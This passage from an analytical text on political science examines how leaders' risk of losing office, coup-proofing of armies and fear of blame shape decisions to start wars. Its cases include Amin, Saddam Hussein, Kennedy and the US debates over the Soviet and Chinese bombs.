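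To separate the effect of insecurity on crises from the effect of crises on insecurity, they first predicted each leader's risk of losing office from factors such as the leader's age and how long that country's leaders usually last. They then used this predicted risk, instead of what happened to the leader, to explain who started crises. They did the same in the other direction, predicting the likelihood of a crisis from factors such as the number of borders a country has.

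In Chiozza and Goemans's study, the average leader had about a 1 per cent chance of starting a crisis in any given year. Leaders with a low risk of losing office were roughly three times as likely to start one as leaders with a high risk. Democratic leaders started crises about half as often as autocrats, but the difference disappeared once Chiozza and Goemans accounted for the risk of losing office. They concluded that democracies are more peaceful partly because their leaders are less secure. They also found that leaders facing a higher risk of crisis had a higher risk of losing office, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public rallies round a leader who faces a foreign threat.

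The method works only if age and usual tenure affect crises solely through the leader's security in office. If older leaders were more cautious for some other reason, part of that caution would look like an effect of insecurity.

The 2003 study combined all ways of losing office, and regular exits are much more common than irregular ones. Separating the two gives a different result. Suppose keeping office is worth 1 to a leader, a safe retirement 0, and punishment −1. The table compares two leaders who each have a 50% chance of losing office in peacetime and a 50% chance of winning a war.

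| Leader and outcome (invented numbers) | Keeps office | Retires safely | Suffers punishment | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects an election: peace | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Expects an election: victory | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.70 |
| Expects an election: defeat | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.00 |
| Expects a revolt: peace | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.10 |
| Expects a revolt: victory | 80% | 4% | 16% | 0.64 |
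| Expects a revolt: defeat | 30% | 14% | 56% | −0.26 |

A leader who expects an election does better on average with peace (0.50) than with war (0.35), because war puts a safe retirement at risk. A leader who expects a revolt does better with war (0.19) than with peace (0.10), because victory could reduce the serious danger of punishment the leader already faces.

The central argument of Chiozza and Goemans (2011) is that leaders who expect forcible removal have little to lose and much to gain from international conflict, while the reverse is true for leaders who expect to leave office in the regular way. They found that fear of forcible removal makes leaders more likely to start conflicts, but insecurity in general does not.

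Goemans's earlier estimates show how much a leader can personally gain or risk by starting a conflict. The next table is for a mixed-regime leader who came to power irregularly, which by itself makes irregular removal more likely.

| What the leader did in the first year | Estimated chance of irregular removal within five years |
|---|---|
| Stayed at peace | 33% |
| Started a crisis and won it | 19% |
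| Started a crisis that ended in a draw | 21% |
| Started a crisis and lost it | About 37% |
| Started a conflict and lost a war | 62% |

If the three crisis outcomes were equally likely, starting a crisis would reduce this leader's risk to about 26 per cent. A crisis would lower the risk as long as the chance of losing a war was below about one in five. Such a leader has a reason to provoke a confrontation but a strong reason to keep it from becoming a war that could go badly.

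The estimates for starting and losing conflicts are firmer than those for winning them. Victory in a crisis had only a weakly significant effect on irregular removal, and victory in a war had no significant effect, so the hope of victory may matter less than the table suggests. Starting a conflict lowered the risk of irregular removal for leaders of autocracies and mixed regimes but not for democratic leaders. Goemans acknowledges that this estimate may overstate the benefit, because leaders in danger may pick the conflicts most likely to keep them in power.

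A conflict can protect the leader who starts it, even without a victory, by occupying or eliminating dangerous opponents. In 1978, as Uganda's economy collapsed and Amin purged his inner circle, two army regiments revolted. He crushed the revolt, and his soldiers started a war by pursuing the survivors into Tanzania. Tanzanian troops later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers where no Tanzanian forces had been. They concluded that Amin's side had executed these men for mutiny and left them there to look like battle casualties. Even so, Tanzanian forces and Ugandan dissidents drove Amin out the next year.

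In the theory, a ruler who fears a violent end may still avoid war if he is very secure in peacetime, because a war he might lose would create a danger that hardly existed before. With the values in the previous example, peace is worth 0.96 to a ruler who has a 98 per cent chance of keeping office and would otherwise be punished. Even if victory made him completely safe, he would need more than a 90 per cent chance of winning to prefer a war in which defeat brought a 40 per cent risk of punishment. He faces the same punishment as the leader who expects a revolt, but it gives him a reason to avoid war. To predict what an autocrat will do, an analyst therefore needs to know how likely he is to be forcibly removed if the country stays at peace.

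### When exile is no longer safe

A safe place to go can also help end a war. A leader who is losing may be willing to give up power in exchange for safety, but the opponents who take over cannot guarantee they will honour the deal once they control the police and the courts. This is the commitment problem again, but here the leader is the side that grows weaker. Exile helps solve it by putting the leader out of the new government's reach.

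In the conference paper *The Price of Justice*, Krcmaric (2014) argues that international prosecution has made exile a less reliable escape for leaders responsible for atrocities. He calls these leaders culpable, a different use of the word from Croco's. He contrasts Amin, who fled in 1979, with Muammar Gaddafi, the ruler of Libya, who stayed in 2011. Several states offered Gaddafi sanctuary, but the International Criminal Court (ICC) had issued a warrant for his arrest, and he fought until rebels killed him.

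To test the argument, Krcmaric compares leaders before and after October 1998, when British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, in London. This was the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international crimes. Before 1998, leaders responsible for atrocities were as likely as others to go into exile. Afterwards they were about seven times less likely. Civil wars also lasted longer when such a leader was in power, but only after 1998.

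The comparison over time is useful because it rules out the explanation that brutal leaders have always been more stubborn. But by the 1990s, the end of the Cold War had also removed some of the protection that superpowers gave to friendly dictators. Krcmaric's explanation also holds only if leaders take the risk of arrest abroad seriously, even though the ICC has no police force and relies on states to make arrests.

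How much that risk matters depends on a leader's chances in the war. If office is again worth 1, prison or death −1, and safe exile 0.2, a leader with a 40 per cent chance of winning expects −0.2 from fighting and would turn down exile if the chance of a later arrest were above one in three. A leader with only a 10 per cent chance of winning expects −0.8 and would turn down exile only if the chance of arrest were above about 83 per cent. The threat of prosecution should therefore do most to prolong wars whose outcome is still fairly uncertain. A leader on the verge of defeat may prefer even a risky exile, particularly as the ICC cannot impose the death penalty and rebels may kill a captured leader without a trial.

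Krcmaric discusses a more optimistic 2006 model by Michael Gilligan, in which the ICC deters some atrocities without keeping dictators in power for longer. If a cornered leader would rather surrender to the ICC than face domestic enemies, other states can refuse to take him in, and leaders who foresee this have less reason to commit crimes. Krcmaric replies that no head of state had ever surrendered voluntarily to an international criminal tribunal, and that Gilligan's model assumes other states lose nothing by sheltering a wanted leader.

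Leaders still go into exile. Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister of Bangladesh, fled to India in August 2024 during a mass uprising, and Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia that December as rebels entered Damascus. Prosecutors may have narrowed the choice of refuge to governments willing to ignore them. A leader has less to gain from a deal that depends on one government's protection than from one that would hold almost anywhere, but may still prefer it to fighting to the end.

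### Whether the record still holds

The figures on leaders' fates end in 2003, and events since the start of 2025 raise the question of whether democratic leaders can still expect a safe retirement. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol in April 2025 for declaring martial law, and he was back in jail by July. Philippine police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025 and sent him to the ICC, which had charged him over killings in his anti-drug campaign. Former French president Nicolas Sarkozy spent about three weeks in prison in autumn 2025 for criminal conspiracy, and former Brazilian president Jair Bolsonaro began a 27-year sentence for plotting a coup.

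Only Yoon would count as punished under Goemans's rule, because the others had been out of office for more than a year. Duterte left in 2022, Bolsonaro at the start of 2023 and Sarkozy in 2012. Courts work slowly, so a one-year limit that suits coups will miss many punishments in democracies. The 7 per cent figure may therefore understate how often democratic leaders are imprisoned, but a few prominent cases can't show by how much, or whether the true rate has risen.

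None of these men went to prison for losing a war, which matters more for the theory of war. Prosecution lowers O, the value of being out of office, and so raises I − O. But in Debs and Goemans's model, a large I − O affects a decision about war only if war changes the leader's chance of staying in power. The democrat in the earlier example, who keeps office half the time whatever happens, would accept a share of 0.45 even if losing office meant a life sentence. A growing risk of prison would, however, make peace less attractive to a leader who believed that a war would postpone an election or a trial.

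In two other recent cases, foreign forces removed autocrats. American troops seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in Caracas in January 2026 and took him to New York for trial. At the end of February, an American and Israeli air campaign killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. Foreign forces carried out fewer than one in ten of the irregular removals that Goemans recorded, and both targets were weaker than the states that attacked them, so most rulers still have more to fear from people at home. But a ruler facing a stronger state can't protect himself just by keeping his generals loyal. He also has less reason to trust a settlement, because a state that can reach him may still do so after he makes concessions.

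## How the risk of a coup affects decisions to go to war

Most autocrats have more to fear from their own officers than from foreign armies. Coups brought down 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002, according to a count by the political scientist Milan Svolik that Egorov and Sonin (2026) cite in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*. An army strong enough to win a war abroad is also strong enough to take power at home, while a weak one may fail to stop an invasion or a rebellion. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma.

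Suppose better army training would cut a ruler's yearly risk of being overthrown by a foreign enemy from 3 to 1 per cent, but raise the risk of a coup from 2 to 6 per cent. The country would be safer from attack, but the ruler's total risk would rise from about 5 to 7 per cent, so he decides against the training.

In *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, Caitlin Talmadge argues that in regimes at risk of a coup, even a pressing foreign threat changes the ruler's priorities only slowly and partially, if at all. To identify these regimes before a war begins, she looks for weak political institutions and a history of conflict between the government and the army.

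### How coup-proofing weakens an army

Coup-proofing means measures that make a coup harder. Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2015), in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, list overlapping security forces, limits on communication between branches, and promotion for loyalty instead of merit. Jonathan Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, adds the rotation of commanders and the diversion of money to units that protect the ruler. (He is not the Powell who modelled war as a commitment problem.)

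| Measure | How it hinders a coup | What it costs in war |
|---|---|---|
| Rival forces, such as presidential guards and party militias | Plotters must win over or defeat several forces | The forces do not cooperate, and the best of them stay near the capital |
| Promotion for loyalty, and purges | Commanders owe their careers to the ruler | Officers are less able and show less initiative |
| Frequent rotation of commanders | Officers have no time to build a following | Commanders do not know their troops |
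| Limits on joint training and communication | Units cannot easily plot or act together | Infantry, tanks and aircraft cannot coordinate |

Mobutu Sese Seko, the ruler of Zaire, at first modernised his army and sent hundreds of officers to Western military schools. After the high command forced him to withdraw his choice of prime minister, he purged many of his most capable soldiers and created special units with overlapping duties. Shortly before the first of two wars in Shaba province in the 1970s, the air force accidentally bombed its own ground troops. Mobutu kept his best units near the capital during those wars, and again when the rebels who overthrew him were marching towards it. Muammar Gaddafi rotated commanders so often during Libya's war with Chad that, according to Powell, his forces did not mount a single tactical counterattack.

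Rulers also buy soldiers' loyalty. Nearly 70 per cent of Zimbabwe's military spending at one time went on officers' allowances, and as little as 5 per cent of Saudi Arabia's went on equipment. Such spending keeps soldiers content without making them much better at fighting.

In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Talmadge examines how armies promote officers, train, organise command and share information. She compares North with South Vietnam, and Iraq with Iran in the 1980s, and argues that these practices explain differences in battlefield performance that wealth, weapons and troop numbers do not. South Vietnam had generous American equipment but often fought worse than the North.

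Narang and Talmadge, in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, tested the argument statistically with a new dataset on relations between governments and armies in wartime. States that engaged in coup-proofing were substantially less likely to win interstate wars, even after controlling for regime type and material strength. States that fear coups may also be badly governed in ways these controls miss, which could explain some of the gap. A newer study, *Capital gains* (2026), argues that rival forces change how much government troops' effectiveness depends on distance from the capital.

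McMahon (2015), in *Protecting the State*, argues that promoting officers for loyalty doesn't always harm an army's performance. A ruler who trusts his officers has less need to stop them from training together, talking to one another or commanding large forces. If a loyal officer is a fifth less competent than the best available one, but the ruler would let the loyal officer use all of his troops' abilities and the other only half, the army fights better under the loyal officer.

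Rival security forces help protect a ruler from coups, but they can do little to stop one while they are fighting abroad. Erica De Bruin studied security forces in many countries and 16 individual cases, and found that rival forces make coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist (Hamilton College, *De Bruin Publishes on Preventing Coups d'état*). Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, found a similar problem in civil wars. Among authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011, heavy coup-proofing was associated with a considerably higher likelihood of civil war when coup risk was high, but made no difference when it was low. He argues that rulers who fear a coup hesitate to send their best units away from the capital.

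Creating a rival force can itself provoke the army. Artem Kyzym argues in a 2025 study that dictators therefore wait for a good moment to do so. Kyzym finds that they add to their rival forces after a failed coup, although the effect is moderate.

### How fear of a coup changes the value of war

Coup-proofing makes defeat more likely, which should discourage a ruler from starting a war. But it also makes his country a more tempting target. A ruler who responds by building a stronger army risks a coup, and his neighbours may see the new army as a threat and arm themselves. Jeremy Graham (2020) argues in *A Tale of Two Dilemmas* that this can trap weaker states in a cycle of coups and conflict.

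War can also protect a ruler from a coup by keeping officers busy and away from the capital, and by making a change of government look dangerous. This gives him a reason to start or prolong a conflict. He can benefit without winning, as long as his army can avoid a disaster.

A successful war may leave a ruler at greater risk of a coup than before, because it can produce a general with a reputation of his own and troops who admire him. Stalin sent Marshal Zhukov, his most famous commander, to a provincial post in 1946. A ruler who foresees this problem may avoid a big war, divide the command, or run operations himself and claim the credit.

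The table combines these effects for a ruler deciding whether to fight, using assumed figures. In it, war cuts the risk of a coup by 60 per cent while it lasts. A ruler who loses has a 50 per cent chance of removal afterwards, and one who wins has a 10 per cent chance, or 30 per cent if victory creates a rival. The strong army wins 70 per cent of the time and the coup-proofed army 30 per cent.

| Ruler (invented numbers) | Chance of removal in peace | During the war | Afterwards, if still in office | Total with war |
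|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong army | 40% | 16% | 22% | 34% |
| Strong army, victory creates a rival | 40% | 16% | 36% | 46% |
| Coup-proofed army | 15% | 6% | 38% | 42% |

Only the ruler in the first row gains by fighting. Coup-proofing removes the incentive to fight because it makes a ruler fairly safe in peacetime and likely to lose a war.

A ruler who does not trust his army can rely instead on missile, chemical weapons and cyber units, which can hurt a foreign enemy but are poorly suited to staging a coup. Cyber units, for example, need few people and no tanks. These forces may prevent war by deterring an attack, but they may also make limited strikes more attractive, because the ruler can order one without first assembling a large force under a general.

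Coup-proofing can also mislead the ruler about his chances of winning a war. Egorov and Sonin observe that dictators often end up with loyal but incompetent subordinates, who keep them badly informed. If such a ruler believes that his coup-proofed army has a 70 per cent chance of winning when the true figure is 30 per cent, the army's weakness will not deter him from war.

### Whether coup risk leads to conflict

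Belkin (2005) argues in *United We Stand?* that a ruler who has divided his armed forces may also want conflict because a dispute abroad can feed suspicion between them, making it harder for them to plot together. Belkin and Evan Schofer tested this on Cold War data, and the book adds case studies of Syria in the early 1970s and Georgia under Eduard Shevardnadze. They conclude that coup risk leads rulers to divide their forces, and that this division gives rulers an incentive for conflict.

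Belkin and Schofer (2003), in *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, measured coup risk with an index that combines past coups, the strength of civil society and the regime's legitimacy. Powell uses this index in a test with 70,313 observations from 1962 to 2000, each covering one state's behaviour towards another in one year. He controls for factors such as wealth, distance, alliances, the balance of power and whether both states were democracies.

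Powell compared states at the 20th percentile of coup risk with states at the 80th. Those at the 80th were 72 per cent more likely to start a militarised dispute, which can be as little as a threat of force, and 150 per cent more likely to start a dispute that became a war.

He then asked whether coup-proofing changes this. One of his measures is the effective number of ground forces that could resist a coup, which weights each force by its size:

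N = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is each force's share of all such troops. A country with 90 per cent of its troops in the army and 10 per cent in a presidential guard has an N of about 1.2, and one with two equal forces has an N of 2. In Powell's estimates, an extra point on the coup-risk index changes the log-odds of starting a dispute by 0.283 − 0.148N. The extra point therefore raises the odds by about 14 per cent in a country with one effective force, hardly changes them with two, and lowers them by about 15 per cent with three.

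Among states at high risk of a coup, the yearly chance of starting a dispute with a given state fell from 1.1 to 0.32 per cent as the number of separate forces rose from the 20th to the 80th percentile. A similar shift on a second measure, which compares regular with paramilitary forces, cut the chance from 2.2 to 1.1 per cent. Powell concludes that rulers with divided armies have less need and less ability to start conflicts.

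This is hard to reconcile with Belkin's argument that divided forces make conflict attractive. Both may hold, but for different rulers, since Powell's coefficients suggest extra forces are associated with more disputes when coup risk is low and fewer when it is high. Powell also offers a different explanation. He thinks rulers want to give powerful officers a foreign task, and he does not claim that conflict divides the army or rallies the public.

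In autocracies at high risk of a coup, moving from low to high military spending per soldier cut the yearly chance of starting a dispute with a given state from 2.1 to 0.8 per cent. In democracies, the same change raised it from 0.14 to 1.5 per cent. Powell argues that this is because autocrats spend the money on keeping officers happy, whereas scrutiny forces democratic governments to spend it on fighting power.

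Powell's results fit Chiozza and Goemans's finding that fear of forcible removal makes leaders more likely to start conflicts. But the index measures background conditions, not plots a ruler knew about, and these conditions may cause both coups and disputes. For example, a country may quarrel with its neighbours after a coup because the new government has changed its foreign policy.

### Whether conflict prevents coups

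If rulers start conflicts to protect themselves from coups, conflicts should make coups less likely. Arbatli and Arbatli (2016), in *External threats and political survival*, found that between 1960 and 2000 a country in a militarised confrontation was about 60 per cent less likely to have a coup attempt in the following year. That would reduce a usual risk of 5 per cent to about 2 per cent. The result held when they compared each country only with itself at other times, and the reduction came mainly from disputes in which the country was involved militarily.

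A ruler who feels safe from his officers may be more willing to start a dispute, so disputes could coincide with fewer coups even if they did not prevent them. To address this problem, Arbatli and Arbatli used disputes involving a country's allies, as the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous (2023) notes in *Military Coup*. An ally's dispute can draw a country into a confrontation that its own ruler did not choose for domestic reasons. The method assumes that the ally's dispute affects coups only by drawing the country in. The results would be misleading if, for example, an ally sent the ruler extra money or troops at the same time.

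Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, used event-history models, which are similar to the hazard models of leaders' tenure, to estimate the chance of a coup during war. They found that coup risk declined during prolonged interstate conflict and found no evidence that war increased it. They argue that a long war closes off many of the ways elites plot and carry out coups. If so, a short war offers less protection, and a ruler who mainly fears his officers has some reason to let a war drag on.

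These results conflict with the older view that a serious foreign threat raises the danger of a coup because it forces the ruler to build a stronger army. McMahon and Branislav Slantchev use a formal model to show that this view may be wrong, because generals who overthrow the government must then defeat the foreign enemy themselves.

Suppose ruling the country is worth 1 to the generals, the ruler offers them 0.4 to stay loyal, and a coup would succeed 60 per cent of the time. Without a foreign threat, a coup is worth 0.6 to them, so they attempt it. Now suppose a dangerous enemy threatens the state, which would have an 80 per cent chance of surviving if the army stayed loyal but only 40 per cent after a coup. Loyalty is then worth 0.32 (0.8 × 0.4) and a coup 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4), so the generals stay loyal. In the model, a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always prevent a coup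 with some mixture of rewards and restrictions.

The leader risks a coup when the generals know more about the threat than he does. If he believes the enemy is dangerous, he offers 0.4 and gives the generals a strong army. If they know the enemy isn't dangerous, they use that army against him.

McMahon extends the model to ask when rulers would deliberately make the outside world more threatening. He concludes that they do so only when they are unsure how serious the threats are. He reports support for the model's predictions in data on pairs of states with disputes between 1950 and 2001.

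Kim (2018), in *International Conflict, International Security Environment, and Military Coups*, argues that earlier studies disagree partly because they mix two kinds of threat. A war or an armed clash is immediate and may keep officers occupied. A hostile neighbourhood can last for decades and justify a large army even when nobody is fighting, which leaves a strong force at home. Arbatli and Arbatli's result concerns disputes, so it doesn't show that living next to a dangerous rival protects a ruler.

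### Whether distrustful rulers turn to other weapons

Brown, Fariss and McMahon reason that coup-proofing an army reduces what each extra dollar of ordinary military spending buys, so rulers who have coup-proofed their armies and face a foreign threat have more reason to seek other sources of strength. Using worldwide data from 1970 to 2001, they found that such rulers were more inclined to seek chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and to form alliances.

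Governments hide weapons programmes, so the data probably miss some, which would make a real relationship harder to detect. Extra units needed to look after such weapons should not make an army look more divided, because the measure counts only ground combat troops. The evidence on alliances is harder to interpret because a ruler with a powerful protector can more safely divide the army, so the alliance may come before the division rather than result from it. The study leaves out proxy forces for lack of data, and it ends too early to test whether rulers now use cyber units in the same way.

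### Saddam Hussein and the war with Iran

Iraq had successful coups in 1958, 1963 and 1968, the last of which brought Saddam Hussein's Ba'ath party to power. As president from 1979, he relied on party supervision of the army, a party militia called the Popular Army, and the Republican Guard, which protected the regime. In September 1980 he invaded Iran.

Coup-proofing had weakened Saddam Hussein's army, but this did not deter him from invading Iran in 1980. He expected Iran's army to be weaker still, since Ayatollah Khomeini had purged the Shah's officers after the 1979 revolution. Saddam also feared that the revolution would spread to Iraq's Shia majority, and he wanted control of a disputed waterway on the border. These motives are enough to explain the invasion, even if he had no wish to keep his officers busy. Iraqi troops took more than a month to capture the border city of Khorramshahr,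 and by mid-1982 Iran had driven them out of most of the territory they had seized.

Saddam's distrust of the army affected how he fought Iran. Powell cites the defence analyst James Quinlivan's observation that Saddam was reluctant to send the Republican Guard to the front even though the Popular Army frequently collapsed in combat. Brown, Fariss and McMahon report that he feared that enlarging his conventional forces to match Iran's would endanger the regime from within. Iraq used chemical weapons, the only unconventional weapons it had, to support its hard-pressed troops.

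In February 1986 Iran captured the al-Faw peninsula, and that summer it recaptured the town of Mehran, which Iraq had just taken. Saddam then gave his generals more freedom, expanded the Republican Guard and let it train realistically for large attacks. In April 1988 Iraqi forces retook al-Faw in less than two days, and Iran accepted a ceasefire that summer.

In Talmadge's account, Saddam made the change when the danger from Iran finally outweighed his fear of a coup. McMahon's argument about loyal officers suggests another explanation, that Saddam could give the Guard more power because he had filled it with men he trusted. Both could be true, since a ruler who must strengthen part of his army will start with the part he fears least. In either case, he made the change almost six years into the war, after heavy losses, which supports Talmadge's view that fear of a coup gives way slowly.

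Saddam stayed in power through eight years of war, which is consistent with Talmadge and Piplani's findings. This one case can't show that the fighting protected him, because his coup-proofing was also meant to keep him in power. After the victory, he had successful generals to worry about. He removed several of them and reportedly put one of the best known, Maher Abd al-Rashid, under house arrest. He also had a very large army with no war to fight, and in August 1990 he sent it into Kuwait. Iraq's debts and Kuwait's oil were probably the main reasons, but a ruler in his position also had reason to fear what idle officers might do at home.

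## Blame for letting a rival achieve a strategic breakthrough

In most of the models so far, peace leaves a leader's position unchanged. But peace is also risky when a rival is working towards a strategic breakthrough, a weapon or technology that would sharply shift the balance of power. If the rival succeeds, the leader who could have stopped it may lose office. The commitment problem gives a declining state a reason to attack a rising one, but its leader shares that reason only if the blame for waiting would come while they could still lose office over it.

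### Why the two kinds of blame differ

A leader is easier to blame for a failed attack than for a breakthrough that nobody prevented, because an attack has a known date and everyone knows who ordered it. A leader who didn't attack can say that the intelligence was poor, that an attack would have failed, or that the new weapon matters less than critics claim, and these claims are hard to disprove. The breakthrough may also come years later, under another leader.

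Suppose a rival works on a weapon for ten years while three governments hold office in turn in the threatened state. The first government has the best chance of stopping the programme, because the rival has few facilities and cannot yet retaliate with the weapon. But that government is also the least likely to be in office when the rival tests the weapon. The third may take the blame, as a leader who inherits a failing war sometimes does, although by then an attack would be very dangerous.

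If an attack prevents the breakthrough, the public never sees the danger it averted. Critics can then argue that the rival's programme would have failed anyway.

### An illustrative decision rule

A simple rule shows how these differences affect a leader who cares only about staying in office. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It uses four quantities:

- b is the chance that the breakthrough comes during the leader's term
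- B is the extra risk of removal that the breakthrough brings
- F is the extra risk of removal after a failed attack
- s is the chance that an attack succeeds

A leader who does nothing faces an extra risk of bB. A successful attack brings no extra risk. A failed one leaves the breakthrough as likely as before, so the leader faces F + bB. Attacking therefore lowers the risk of removal only if

(1 − s)(F + bB) < bB

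which is the same as

s > F/(F + bB)

The table sets F at 0.4 and B at 0.3.

| Chance of a breakthrough during the term (b) | Extra risk if the leader waits | Extra risk after a failed attack | Chance of success needed to justify an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 57% |

Two leaders whose generals both promise an 80 per cent chance of success would therefore choose differently if one had a b of 0.5 and the other a b of 0.1. By attacking, the first would cut the extra risk from 15 to 11 per cent, while the second would raise it from 3 to nearly 9 per cent. A ruler who expects to govern for twenty years has a higher b than a president with two years left, and so has more reason to attack, if someone at home could remove him for allowing the breakthrough.

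Under the rule, a leader can also count an attack as a success if it only delays the rival. A five-year delay may not justify the attack for the country, which will face the same problem again, but it serves a leader who will leave office in four years as well as a permanent solution would.

The rule leaves out any political damage from a successful attack, such as casualties, retaliation or condemnation by allies. If success still added 0.05 to the risk of removal, the threshold would rise from 73 to 80 per cent for the leader with a b of 0.5. The leader with a b of 0.1 would never gain by attacking, because even certain success would add more to the risk of removal than waiting would.

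### The loss of China and the missile gap

American politics in the early Cold War shows that opponents can make inaction politically damaging for a leader. After Mao Zedong's Communists took power in October 1949, Republicans accused President Truman's administration of having "lost" China. The State Department had tried to answer this charge in advance by publishing the China White Paper in August, a long collection of documents in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson argued that the outcome had been beyond American control. The accusations continued, and Senator Joseph McCarthy soon added the claim that Communists were working inside the State Department.

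Truman did not run in 1952, and the Republicans won. The stalemated war in Korea probably mattered more to voters than China, so the election is weak evidence of the size of B. The charge may have had more effect on later presidents. Lyndon Johnson told the biographer Doris Kearns that Truman and Acheson had lost their effectiveness from the day the Communists took over in China. The White Paper may also have been right that Washington could not have changed the result, in which case Truman took the blame for something he could not have prevented.

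After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, Democrats claimed that President Eisenhower was letting Moscow build a large lead in long-range missiles, which became known as the missile gap. John F. Kennedy repeated the claim in his 1960 campaign. The Soviet lead did not exist, and in September 1961 an American intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers. Eisenhower could not run for a third term, so voters who believed the charge could punish only his vice-president, Richard Nixon, who lost the popular vote by about 0.2 percentage points. The race was so close that many other issues could have decided it.

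### The Soviet bomb, 1946 to 1954

In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime atomic bomb project, wrote that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy the capacity of any country outside its close alliances to make atomic weapons once that country began making them. The government did not adopt this policy. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before mid-1950 and would most probably have one in mid-1953. A president who won the 1948 election would leave office in January 1953, so by the CIA's estimate the breakthrough would probably come under a successor.

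The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Truman announced the test before Moscow did and said his government had always expected other nations to develop the weapon. Four months later he announced that the United States would work on a hydrogen bomb.

The CIA's dates fit the decision rule, but documents from the period show other reasons for restraint. NSC 68, the policy paper that Truman's advisers drafted in 1950, rejected a preventive attack. It judged that atomic bombing would not force the Soviet leadership to give in, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. That September Truman said in a broadcast to the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, and the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who had publicly advocated it. An attack would therefore have hurt Truman politically even if it had gone well.

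In a 1953 letter to Dulles, Eisenhower raised the idea of choosing the moment for war. In August 1954 he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war. By then the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device and could have retaliated.

### Kennedy's remark about impeachment

During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy was recorded discussing what would have happened to him if he had not acted. American aircraft had photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and on the evening of 23 October 1962, shortly after signing the order for a naval blockade, he talked alone with his brother Robert, the attorney general. The president said that he had not had any choice. Robert answered that the president would have been impeached, and Kennedy agreed: "Well, I think I would have been impeached." The National Security Archive, a research institute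 at George Washington University, has published the recording with a transcript by the historians Ernest May and Philip Zelikow.

Kennedy thought the grounds would have been that "I said they wouldn't do it". In September he had told the public that there was no evidence of offensive missiles in Cuba and that their arrival would raise the gravest issues. This made him unusually easy to blame. Congressional elections were two weeks away, and b was close to 1 because the missiles had already arrived. If B were 0.6, an attack with more than a 40 per cent chance of success would have lowered his risk of removal.

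Yet Kennedy chose a blockade over the air strike he had favoured on the first day. The rule offers only two options, and the blockade was a third. It was visible enough to answer the charge of doing nothing and less likely than an air strike to end in disaster. Robert told him that he "couldn't have done any less". The president also feared a nuclear war, which he had called "obviously the final failure" on 18 October. He made his remark about impeachment after he had decided, and only after his brother had suggested the idea, so it shows that he expected blame but not that this expectation determined his choice.

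The way the Cuban missile crisis ended also suggests that Kennedy worried about blame. He had his brother promise the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey, on condition that the promise stayed secret. People at home could not remove him from office over a concession they did not know about.

### China's bomb, 1963 to 1964

According to one adviser, Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, remembered him wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from this recollection and many declassified documents. Participants in a June 1963 White House meeting on the nuclear test ban discussed a possible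 "accidental drop" on the facilities, according to a diary entry in Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

If an attack had been anonymous or passed off as an accident, nobody could have pinned it on the president, so failure would have hurt him less. If secrecy cut F from 0.4 to 0.1, a leader with a b of 0.5 could justify an attack with a 40 per cent chance of success, while an open attack would need a 73 per cent chance. Kennedy also wanted the Soviet Union to join in, which would have spread the blame and helped with the military task. Khrushchev showed no interest when Kennedy raised the problem in 1961, and later approaches also failed.

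After Kennedy's death, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner (no relation to the new president), finished a study of four ways to attack the programme.

| Method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Open American air attack | Complete destruction would take a great many sorties |
| Air attack by Taiwan | Taiwan lacked the capability, and the United States could not hide its help |
| Sabotage by agents inside China | There were no such agents |
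| Sabotage team of 100 men, dropped by Taiwan | The team could do great damage but not destroy a plant completely |

In *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action*, Robert Johnson (1964) estimated that even a successful attack would put China's facilities out of operation for only about four or five years. He also asked how people would react to a "half-finished" effort if the United States missed some sites and China went on making weapons. Under the decision rule, this is the worst outcome for the leader, who takes the blame for the attack and later for the bomb as well.

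A raid on the supposed plutonium reactor at Baotou would probably not have delayed China's first nuclear test. American analysts thought China would use plutonium and believed the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was unfinished, but Lanzhou had produced its first satisfactory weapons material by January 1964.

Robert Johnson concluded that the Chinese threat was too small to justify great political costs or high military risks. Others in the government disagreed. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. Burr and Richelson think he may only have meant that he wanted more analysis. A Defense Department report quoted in The Irish Times' *Military action to curb China's power debated* warned that a later conflict with China might put 100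 million lives at risk. That December, after China's test, an arms control official, George Rathjens, argued that a successful attack could discourage other countries from building the bomb. According to Burr's *The United States, China, and the Bomb*, Rathjens's recommendation did not reach the final report of the committee he was assisting.

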